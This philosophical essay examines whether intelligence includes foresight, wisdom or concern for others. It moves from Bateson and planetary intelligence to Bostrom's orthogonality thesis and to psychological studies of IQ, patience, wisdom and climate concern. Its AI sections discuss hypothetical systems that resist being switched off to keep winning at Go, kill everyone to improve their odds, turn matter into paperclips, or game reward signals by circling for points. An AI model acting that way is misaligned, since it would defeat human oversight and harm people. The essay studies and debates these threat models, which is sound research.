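In a 1970 lecture, *Form, Substance and Difference*, the British anthropologist Gregory Bateson said that the real unit of survival under natural selection is the organism plus its environment. He thought Darwinian theory had made a great error by taking that unit to be the individual, the family line, the subspecies or some similar group. He argued that an organism that considers only its own survival when choosing how to adapt ruins its environment and so destroys itself.

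Bateson said that the previous hundred years had shown empirically that an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself. People did serious damage to their surroundings in that period, but the human population more than doubled. Other species have also survived the damage they caused. Cyanobacteria changed the whole atmosphere and are still common today. A contagious cancer of dogs has survived for thousands of years by spreading to new dogs, regardless of what happens to its earlier hosts. Destroying an environment is fatal only to those who can't adapt to the new one or leave, and the agent who empties the lake can take the money and move away.

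Bateson's reasoning also has a gap, because natural selection needn't favour what is good for an organism and its environment together, even though every organism depends on its environment. Greedy animals, for example, can outbreed restrained ones on the same pasture. His argument is stronger as a warning to humans, who have only one planet, than as a correction to Darwin.

Bateson applied the same boundary to the mind. In *Bateson and the functionalist project*, Gillard quotes Bateson's conclusion that the unit of evolutionary survival is "identical with the unit of mind". Bateson thought of information as a difference that makes a difference, and of a mind as a circuit along which such differences travel. His best-known example is a blind man walking with a stick. When the tip touches the kerb, the man feels it in his hand and changes his step, and the tip then touches something new. What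 happens inside the man's body isn't enough to explain how he walks, so Bateson included the stick and the street in the system, though the stick is no longer part of it when the man sits down to lunch.

In the case of the polluting process, the boundary depends on who learns about the pollution's effects. If nobody tells the employee about the fish, the state of the river doesn't affect what the employee does next, and the circuit is incomplete. If the poison reaches the town's drinking water fifty years later, the circuit closes, but perhaps only after the employee has died. Bateson's account gives people a good reason to use foresight to look for such long circuits, but it gives the employee a reason to act on them only if the employee cares about the people who will drink the water.

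Bateson also shifted attention from the survival of creatures to the survival of ideas. According to Edge's *Gregory Bateson*, he held that descriptions that stay true for longer outlast the others, and that this gave a new perspective on ethics. But people practised slavery for thousands of years, so an idea can last a long time without being good.

### Planetary intelligence

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, ask whether a planet can be intelligent. They define planetary intelligence as acquiring and applying collective knowledge on a planetary scale, in a way that becomes part of how the planet's connected systems work, including its air, oceans, rocks and life. They divide a planet's possible history into four stages, using "technosphere" to mean all of a planet's technology and related activity.

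| Stage | Effect on the planet | Example | Possible signs in the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Life has little influence on air, water and rock | Earth before about 2.5 billion years ago | Gases close to chemical equilibrium, perhaps mostly carbon dioxide |
| Mature biosphere | Life strongly influences all of them and may help to stabilise them | Earth before industry | Gases far from equilibrium, such as plentiful oxygen |
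| Immature technosphere | Technology changes the planet by accident | Earth today | Pollutants such as CFCs, and altered levels of carbon dioxide and methane |
| Mature technosphere | Technology deliberately keeps the planet stable and productive | None known | Many gases held at chosen levels |

They propose five properties that a planet with this kind of intelligence should have:

- Emergence: the whole planet has abilities that its separate organisms lack.
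- Networks: information flows through the connections between life, air, water and rock.
- Meaning: some of this information matters to the system that receives it, as a rising sugar level matters to a bacterium.
- Complex adaptation: many semi-independent parts create large patterns, which then influence the parts.
- Autopoiesis, or self-production: the system keeps making the conditions it needs to continue.

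Today's Earth does well on the first four of Frank and colleagues' criteria but poorly on the last, because industry is undermining the conditions it depends on. They therefore give it less planetary intelligence than an earlier Earth with forests and microbes but no factories. Cockroaches pose a similar problem for Sternberg's use of adaptation, but Frank and colleagues accept the strange ranking. They can do so because they are ranking planets and don't claim that microbes are cleverer than people.

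They illustrate the danger with a ratio from a 2021 model of planets and their civilisations:

γ = (S × P × N) ÷ (B × ΔT)

S is how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, P is emissions per person, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the birth rate without technology and ΔT is the warming the civilisation can tolerate. Roughly, γ compares the time a population takes to grow with the time it takes to overheat its planet. Suppose a population at its maximum size warms its planet by 0.04°C a year and can tolerate 2°C, so it reaches the limit in 50 years. With a birth rate of 1 per cent a year, the growth time is about 100 years, so γ is 100 divided by 50, or 2. When γ is above 1, the climate changes faster than the civilisation can cope with. In one run of the model, starting from Earth's conditions in 1850, the crisis begins around the year 2800 and the population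 halves within three centuries. Frank and colleagues use the model to compare types of planet, so the dates aren't a forecast.

Halving emissions per person would reduce γ to 1. Learning to tolerate 4°C, perhaps with sea walls and air conditioning, would do the same, however many other species died. The ratio measures whether a civilisation lasts, and concern for other living things affects it only through the civilisation's own survival.

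### Evidence for an intelligent planet

A planet's stability wouldn't be enough to show that it is intelligent, since a planet can be stable by luck or through ordinary chemistry. Oxygen alone wouldn't be enough either, because some lifeless planets may produce it. Frank and colleagues think that on a living planet a change in oxygen can act as a signal and cause a response. Their example is methane-producing microbes, which may help keep oxygen below about 30 per cent of the atmosphere.

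A sceptic can say the same about a thermostat, which responds to temperature without knowing anything. In *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, Briggs makes a similar objection to one of the paper's smaller examples, saying that slime mould finding its way through a maze is only following an algorithm. That can't settle the matter alone, since a chess program follows an algorithm too. But feedback that corrects a disturbance after it arrives needs no foresight, and the evidence about oxygen shows at most this kind of correction.

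Scientists have long disputed how such feedbacks could arise. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis held that life keeps the Earth fit for life. Critics objected that planets don't compete and reproduce, so natural selection couldn't have built a self-regulating one. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that questions remain about how well the feedbacks work, but cite newer research on how selection might favour them.

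People provide better evidence of foresight. Scientists predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, and governments restricted them. Frank and colleagues call this only a nascent case of planetary intelligence because separate individuals and governments made the decisions. They don't think a good outcome is enough, because a benevolent dictator who looked after the whole planet would still be exercising local control and so arguably wouldn't qualify. But all collective decisions, including a brain's, come from local parts, and Frank and colleagues don't say exactly how much coordination would turn many governments into one intelligence.

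Telescopes might eventually help test whether civilisations need planetary intelligence to last. Frank and colleagues expect that any civilisation we detect will probably be older than ours, because long-lived ones can be found for longer. If astronomers found many such civilisations, all on planets with carefully regulated atmospheres, this would support the idea, but it would not show whether the inhabitants were kind. One of the paper's examples of good management is turning deserts green, which would be bad for the animals that live there. Frank and colleagues ask "sustainability for whom?" and say the question is as much moral as scientific.

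### Staying alive

In autumn 2024, Adam Frank joined a group of scientists, philosophers and writers in Tuscany to discuss what intelligence is. Big Think's *The case for expanding the definition of intelligence* reports that they converged on a definition of intelligence as the ability of a system, such as a cell, plant, mind or civilisation, to perceive, adapt, relate and react within its context so as to stay viable. The article concludes that our civilisation is not acting intelligently, because it puts individual success before the well-being of all forms of life.

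The inference needs an extra step because the definition concerns the system's own viability. A civilisation could satisfy it by protecting the species it needs and ignoring the rest. The contagious dog cancer also reacts to its surroundings and stays viable, at its hosts' expense. If "relate" means relating well to others, the definition includes concern for them, but the group then has to say which others count.

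Some of the evidence for such a broad view is also uncertain. Big Think describes an experiment in which plants seemed to learn that air from a fan signalled light. When the biologist Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants in 2020, he found no evidence of this learning.

A definition of intelligence drawn from biology need not include good results. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) covers physical systems, living things and AI, and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He divides it into solving, which deals with the current step, and planning, which arranges the steps. Many of the goals come from survival, but many also come from sport and art. A species that planned very well could count as intelligent under this definition even if it then died out.

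### Whether intelligence destroys itself

Some people think this is what usually happens. According to the self-destruction hypothesis, species clever enough to build advanced technology tend to ruin themselves with it, through war or environmental damage. One argument for it is that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The astronomer Frank Drake's equation for the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy can be shortened to

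N = M × L

where M is the number of planets on which a technical civilisation ever develops and L is the fraction of a planet's lifetime that the civilisation lasts. Suppose a planet lasts 10 billion years. If a million planets develop civilisations and each lasts 10,000 years, L is one in a million and N is 1. But if only a thousand planets do so and each civilisation lasts 10 million years, N is also 1. Silence therefore can't tell us whether civilisations are short-lived or merely rare. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) suggests that hopes affect which answer people prefer. Those who think we are alone can believe that the hard part is behind us, while those who expect life to be common have to explain the silence by something that happens later.

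In a 1995 exchange, reprinted as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), the two scientists disagreed about whether intelligence helps a species. Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, estimated that there may have been 50 billion species on Earth, of which one developed the intelligence to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times. He suggested that either natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence or high intelligence is extremely difficult to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. He added that civilisations are always short-lived.

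Sagan, an astronomer, replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. He also argued that a planet needs only one intelligent species, and the Earth produced one with about 5 billion years to spare. He said that if one planet is too small a sample to generalise from, then Mayr's one in 50 billion is no use either.

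A trait's rarity is weak evidence about its usefulness. Elephants' trunks are rare, for example, but they help elephants. Mayr's second explanation, that intelligence is hard to acquire, would explain why so few species have it even if it were a great advantage to any that did. His point about civilisations is also weak evidence that intelligence endangers a species, because a civilisation can end while its people survive. The Maya abandoned many of their great cities, but millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

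Sagan's best example of a benefit was defence against asteroids. He put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding such an impact for 10,000 years but less than a 1 per cent chance for a million years, so any civilisation that lasts a million years will almost certainly need the technology to find and deflect asteroids. Mayr objected that surviving earlier impacts wouldn't select for skill in electronics. He was right about selection, but people can also build a defence because they foresee the danger.

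Carl Sagan and Ernst Mayr could not have debated whether intelligence helps a species survive if they had defined intelligence as requiring good outcomes. If the definition included survival, Sagan would be right whatever the fossil record showed. Anyone who asks whether intelligence is harmful is using the word for something that could have good or bad results.

### Foresight without feeling

In *If Nietzsche Were a Narwhal* (2022), Justin Gregg, who studies animal behaviour, argues that human intelligence may be a liability, partly because of what he calls prognostic myopia. People can foresee and change the distant future, but they have trouble feeling that it matters. Gregg thinks this is because the feelings that drive our decisions evolved to deal with immediate problems, such as hunger and danger, while our ability to imagine the distant future came later and didn't bring similar feelings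 about it.

In terms of the light cone, a person's goals can reach much further than a dog's, which don't extend to the next century, but the person may care very little about the most distant ones. Doctor and colleagues allow for this by sketching cones of uneven density, including one for a "futurist" who cares mainly about what is to come. The outline of a cone shows what someone could care about, so two people with the same outline may make very different decisions.

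Prognostic myopia can also describe two kinds of people. Suppose two homeowners correctly predict that the sea will flood their town in 2100. The first wants the town to be safe for later generations and supports a sea wall in principle, but opposes every tax that would pay for it. The second doesn't mind what happens after 2080. A goal-directed definition gives grounds to fault the first homeowner, who is failing at their own goal. A more vivid sense of the future might help that person to vote for the tax, but the second would still not mind the flood.

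## Whether wisdom and good goals are part of intelligence

A homeowner may correctly predict a flood and not mind it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person thinks badly or only cares too little.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom, though English speakers often use one word for both. Cleverness is the ability to find and take the steps that lead to whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but he calls it "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness and also requires moral virtue, because virtue makes people aim at the right goal. The employee who knew that the fish would die was clever but, on this account, could not have been practically wise.

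Aristotle's reason is that practical thinking starts from a premise about what is best. He says only a good person sees this premise correctly, since wickedness deceives people about it. On this view, the employee made a mistake about how much a bonus is worth compared with a river. This argument for including concern in the definition of intelligence works only if that comparison has a correct answer.

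For Aristotle, neither good results nor good feelings are enough. He says that someone who reaches the right action through false reasoning has not deliberated well, which rules out the careless employee whose cheap solvent happened to be harmless. He also says that children and animals can be naturally brave or just, but that without reason these qualities do harm, as a strong body that can't see may fall heavily. An employee who loved the river but never checked the solvent lacks foresight.

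We can use one of his remarks to decide whether intelligence is more like cleverness or practical wisdom. In a skill, he says, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is better than one who can't find the right note. Similarly, an employee who knowingly poisons a river may be a better chemist than one who does it by accident, though a worse person. Most people would probably also call the first employee more intelligent. If so, they treat intelligence as a skill, closer to cleverness than to practical wisdom.

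Aristotle says practical wisdom concerns what is good for human beings, so having it would not necessarily lead someone to protect the living world. He credits the statesman Pericles with practical wisdom for seeing what was good for himself and for people in general. A practically wise person might care about a river only because people drink from it.

### Gardner's limits

Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences extended the word "intelligence" to music and to understanding other people. But in *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2001), taken from a book he published in 1999, he says some new theories had stretched the word too far, like an elastic band. He would exclude character, motivation, will, creativity and morality.

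One of his reasons is that people disagree about values. Nearly everyone might accept the Golden Rule, but a test of intelligence that included morality would have to take sides on abortion, capital punishment and the treatment of strangers. This objection applies mainly to including concern, since examiners could still agree on whether a student had foreseen a harm.

Gardner also points out that people's moral reasoning often doesn't match their conduct. Many people who hid Jews during the Second World War had little education, while by his count eight of the fourteen men who planned how to carry out the Final Solution held doctorates. He thinks Hitler and Stalin probably knew what their cultures considered moral, and either didn't care or followed codes of their own. Likewise, a person who is sensitive to other people's feelings can foresee their reactions and manipulate them without being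 concerned for them.

The doctorates show that highly educated people can have murderous aims, but not how often they do. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) repeats a contrary observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The exceptions include Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Many other scientists had personal reasons to oppose a government that persecuted them or their colleagues, so their opposition is weak evidence about the effects of intelligence.

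Gardner's own definition of an intelligence weakens his argument from disagreement, because it depends on what at least one culture values. He could reply that a culture's values determine which skills are worth studying, and that people with different values can still agree on who has those skills.

He still wants society to value goodness. He says American colleges already consider both an applicant's good citizenship and their test scores, without treating them as the same quality. He cites Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned the public about pesticides, as one example of a person who combined several virtues. People who use separate words for intelligence and goodness can praise her both for foreseeing the damage and for caring about it.

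### The same processes with different purposes

Sternberg (2021) argues in *Meta-Intelligence* that people invented the separate categories of intelligence, creativity and wisdom for convenience. He says all three use the same seven processes: recognising that a problem exists, defining it, representing it mentally, allocating time and resources, forming a strategy, monitoring progress and evaluating the solution.

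He applies this list to a choice between two vaccines (intelligence), the design of a car to replace one that isn't selling (creativity), and a dispute between two countries over a shared water source (wisdom). The countries, for instance, have to work out whether one is taking more than its share or whether they disagree about what a fair share is. They might then appoint a joint commission and check whether both sides accept its solution. According to Sternberg, the three problems differ in their purpose, which is to analyse information, produce something new and find a common good, respectively. He calls the ability to understand, control and coordinate all three kinds of thinking "meta-intelligence".

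This is a good reason for psychologists to study them together, but it doesn't make wisdom part of intelligence. If a fair negotiator and a selfish one go through the same seven steps and differ only in their aims, then they have the same ability but care about different things, and Gardner could accept all of this.

Sternberg adds that people need certain attitudes as well as processes, because they have to want to use their abilities. This fits the employee who never ordered the toxicity test but may have been able to foresee the harm.

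In the same article, Sternberg says that many intelligent people are not particularly wise, and that tests of intelligence and wisdom correlate only modestly. Yet in *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), a discussion between the three psychologists, he had included thinking wisely in the definition of intelligence.

James Flynn brings values into intelligence in another way. He would rank the mental problems that a particular society most wants people to solve, then see who learns to solve them better or faster, given equal opportunity. In a society that put healthy rivers first, skill at keeping rivers healthy would be a large part of intelligence. The society's values would determine which problems matter most, but a person could be good at solving them without sharing those values.

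### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. This orthogonality thesis goes further than saying that ability and goodness are different things. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like north and east on a map, where knowing how far north a town is doesn't tell you how far east it is.

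Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Intelligence therefore includes foresight but doesn't require a good outcome. Concern for others belongs among an agent's goals, unless it is useful for achieving some other goal.

Part of the thesis follows from this definition. If intelligence is skill at finding means, a cruel or pointless goal can't by itself make an agent less intelligent. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. But the definition doesn't show that a highly intelligent AI with that goal could exist. Engineers define a car's top speed without mentioning its weight, but that doesn't mean they could build a 100-tonne car that goes 300 miles an hour.

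Bostrom therefore needs a further claim about possible minds. He finds some support in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could believe that saving the fish would be good and still not want to save them. Bostrom says his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate action on their own. Another desire might overpower those beliefs, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. An artificial mind might also have nothing like human beliefs and desires.

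Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom says it may be, but that the man could still predict and plan perfectly well. The homeowner who doesn't mind what happens after 2080 has a similar gap in concern, but may be dead by then, while the man will certainly feel Tuesday's pain.

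Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it is easy to give an AI a particular goal.

An agent can be possible but very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then write as if they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom's argument can refute the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show how often intelligent systems will turn out callous.

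In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might make an AI kinder. It might treat people well because this served its other goals, develop lasting habits of benevolence, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely in very intelligent systems unless designers deliberately prepared for them. The ten factory owners illustrate the problem with relying on self-interest, since a selfish owner stops dumping only while the others can punish dumping.

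### Two meanings of intelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the word's meaning shifts in a common argument about the danger of such minds:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
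2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore puts humanity's existence at risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". They take the first to be about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second to be about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to ask this too.

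They imagine a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to think about more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult who plays chess with a child may decide to lose because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

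Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. The machine can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it without accepting that it is. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping the promise is better is false when both choices lead to the same number of wins. A more intelligent machine would then be less likely to believe it.

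Häggström also explains why a machine might examine its goal and keep it. Suppose an AI that maximises the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will normally keep the goal it has. Likewise, the impatient agent that empties the lake would judge whether to start caring about the village by the catch alone, and would conclude that caring was a mistake.

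There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's stories, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees for the sake of the paperclips and so acquires a real concern for ecosystems without any moral insight.

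Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. People often seem not to have one. Someone can invent a goal afterwards to fit almost any behaviour, for example by saying that the adult who let the child win was pursuing enjoyment all along. This makes the claim that all intelligence serves a goal very hard to test.

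Müller and Cannon are right that the ability to question goals is a normal part of human thinking, and a definition of intelligence could reasonably include it. But an agent can question a goal thoroughly and still keep it, so including this ability wouldn't make concern for others part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

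### Whether learning a goal leads to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, describes how questioning a goal might lead to concern for others. He starts by noting that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether clips too small to hold any paper do. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, turning all the people and paper into paperclips would defeat the purpose.

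No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its goal is. It would do this by making its beliefs and possible goals coherent, so that they fit together. He argues that an incoherent agent works against itself. His example is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there.

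A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. But software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a program's future self and a different agent that carries on its goals. Petersen extends this reasoning backwards to the designers who gave the machine its goal, and from them to other people. He thinks a machine trying to make everyone's goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

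The weakest step is probably from learning other people's goals to sharing them. People can learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce and still use contraception. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

Petersen also accepts that a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal might have nothing to learn, and would then be as dangerous as Bostrom fears. He estimates a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical. He doesn't calculate this figure from his premises, but the steps of a long argument can be unlikely to all be true even when each is plausible. For example, if six independent steps each have an 82 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 30 per cent.

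### Knowing what is right and doing it

A more direct argument is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and therefore do it. Häggström explains that this requires three disputed claims:

- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (his version of moral cognitivism).
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

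If all three are true, the paperclip maximiser would give up its goal. If morality also requires concern, enough intelligence would bring concern with it. Häggström doubts that all three are true.

Some of these ideas are popular among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, in which 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, though usually in a weaker form than the argument needs. If the answers were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views, but Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

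Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They could say the same about a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone. They tie moral judgement to motivation by restricting what counts as a moral judgement, much as Sternberg ties intelligence to survival by building survival into adaptive intelligence, but restricting a term doesn't change what anyone does.

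A superintelligence that obeyed moral truths might still destroy the living world. Häggström describes a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if pleasure were all that mattered morally. A moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could, including people, into whatever form produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Presumably it would convert rivers and forests too. Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and converting nearly everything else. Good goals and concern for ecosystems are therefore separate requirements, unless the correct morality values ecosystems.

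### Learning values along with everything else

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other important features of the world may depend on each other. If so, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might damage its general intelligence. Railton's view allows for exceptions, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but a callous superintelligence would be less likely if he is right.

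Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Bostrom had already allowed for this in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He said that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its motives would be up to its designers.

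People seem to revise their goals after reflection, which is a problem for Dung's view. He suggests that final goals in humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But hunger strikers act against the drive to eat for the sake of a cause, so reflection can at least change which goal people act on. Dung's more convincing reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence could be independent of final goals in machines even if it isn't in people.

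His evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. Designers can train capable programs on very simple rewards, and some video-game programs have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. However, Dung leaves open whether the same would hold for a system that could solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If a system could learn some of those abilities only while pursuing certain goals, its intelligence would limit which goals it could have.

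## Correlations between mental ability and concern for the future

How ability relates to goals is easier to study in people than in machines, because psychologists can test whether people who score higher on mental tests also think further ahead and do less damage. The links they have found are mostly weak. High scorers are somewhat more willing to wait for their own rewards and slightly wiser by some measures, but in a large American survey they were no more worried about climate change than other respondents.

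These findings are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Small ones are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into numbers of people. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the share of people in the top half on one measure who are also in the top half on the other is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. If r is 0, the share is 50 per cent, the same as chance. The table applies this formula to the main results, with school examinations for comparison.

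| What researchers compared with test scores | Correlation | Of 100 people in the top half on the test, number in the top half on the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Examination results at 16 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Patience in waiting for rewards | 0.23 | 57 |
| Wisdom, as judged by raters | 0.15 | 55 |
| Wisdom, as people describe their own | 0.03 | 51 |
| Perceived climate risk (mathematical test) | −0.09 | 47 |

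If IQ correlated with concern for the future as strongly as it does with examination results, Sternberg's broad definition would be partly redundant, because an employer who picked people by IQ would mostly get people who care about the future anyway. A weak correlation would show that the two are different traits, but not whether the word "intelligence" should cover both.

### Waiting for a larger reward

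Psychologists measure discounting by offering people choices such as $50 today or $100 in a year. They vary the amounts and delays to estimate how quickly a reward loses value for each person as the wait gets longer.

Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies of intelligence and discounting in 2008. According to the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, they found an average correlation of −0.23 between the two, so people with higher intelligence scores tended to give later rewards more weight. The result didn't depend on the kind of intelligence test or discounting task. It was weaker in studies where participants had only a chance of receiving real money. Walter Mischel and Ralph Metzner had found a link of similar size, 0.29, in children who chose between a sweet now and a better one later.

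Some of this patience may come from skill at arithmetic. Turning down $50 today for $100 in a year earns a return of 100 per cent. Someone who needs $50 now could choose the $100, borrow $50 at 10 per cent interest, and have $45 left after repaying the loan. A person who works this out will look patient even if they care no more about next year than anyone else does. But someone who is behind on the rent and can't borrow may have a good reason to take the $50.

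Income and education could explain part of the correlation. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* adjusted for both, and for age, sex and chronic illness, in just under 400 people. Those with lower cognitive scores still discounted more steeply, even when the researchers excluded the ten people with the lowest scores on a dementia screening test. Neither education nor income was clearly linked to discounting after adjustment for cognition. But low scores in old age partly reflect illness and decline, so the finding may not apply to lifelong differences in ability.

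In all these tasks, the person who waits is the one who gets the reward. The homeowner who doesn't mind what happens after 2080 might still wait ten years for a larger pension. The studies are fair evidence that high scorers give more weight to their own future, but they don't show whether high scorers care more about people who aren't born yet.

### Wisdom and test scores

Wisdom should be closer to what Sternberg wants, since psychologists often define it partly by concern for others. In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) found an average correlation of about 0.12 between wisdom and intelligence across 16 articles and unpublished projects. They found no sign that selective publication of stronger results had inflated this figure.

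The correlation depended on how researchers measured wisdom. In the best-known method, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, people think aloud about a difficult problem, such as what to consider when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answers for knowledge about life, knowledge of how to handle its problems, attention to context, tolerance of different values, and awareness of uncertainty. Scores on this test correlated 0.22 with intelligence. The average correlation was 0.15 for all the methods that use raters. It was only 0.03 for questionnaires with statements such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life", and a correlation that small could easily be chance.

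There are two plausible reasons for the difference. People who know a lot and express themselves well have an advantage when thinking aloud, and wisdom did correlate more strongly with tests of vocabulary and knowledge (0.21) than with tests of reasoning about new problems (0.07). On questionnaires, as Dong and colleagues point out, wise people may rate themselves modestly because they know their limits, while foolish people may think they are wise.

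Even the correlation of 0.22 is low for two mental tests. If a general factor accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in performance, as Carroll found, two typical tests should correlate at very roughly 0.4. Measurement error probably makes the link with wisdom look weaker than it is, because raters disagree and people's performance varies from day to day. Still, wisdom doesn't look like just another mental ability missing from IQ tests.

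It is also unclear how well these measures capture concern. In *How to measure wisdom*, three questionnaires had correlations of between 0.26 and 0.39 with empathy, but the Berlin paradigm, the wisdom measure with the clearest link to intelligence, had a correlation of about zero. The questionnaires may have correlated with empathy partly because people who describe themselves as wise also like to describe themselves as kind. In the same study, one questionnaire had a correlation of 0.22 with a reasoning test and another had a correlation of −0.15, so whether clever people appear wiser or less wise can depend on the questionnaire.

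*Wisdom and value orientations* compared six measures of wisdom with people's values. Universalism, which includes care for all people and for nature, is the value closest to ecological concern. Benevolence is care for the people one knows. Each of these two values correlated positively with only two of the six measures. Someone could therefore score well on most of these measures without caring much about nature, so a correlation between IQ and wisdom is only indirect evidence about ecological concern.

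### Mathematical skill and climate risk

A common explanation for public indifference to climate change is that the science is hard to understand. If so, people who understand science and numbers better should be more worried. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, tested this prediction with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults.

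The participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 mathematical problems. One problem was about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1.00 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, though many people say 10.)

People who scored higher on science and mathematics questions perceived slightly less risk, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics. On average, someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean in mathematics would rate the risk only about 0.3 points lower than someone with a mean score.

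People's values mattered far more. Those who favoured social hierarchy and disliked interference with individuals gave an average rating of 3.15, while those who favoured equality and collective action gave 7.4. People with higher combined scores in science and mathematics were less worried in the first group (a correlation of −0.12) but more worried in the second (0.08), so the two groups disagreed most among their highest scorers. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about nuclear power.

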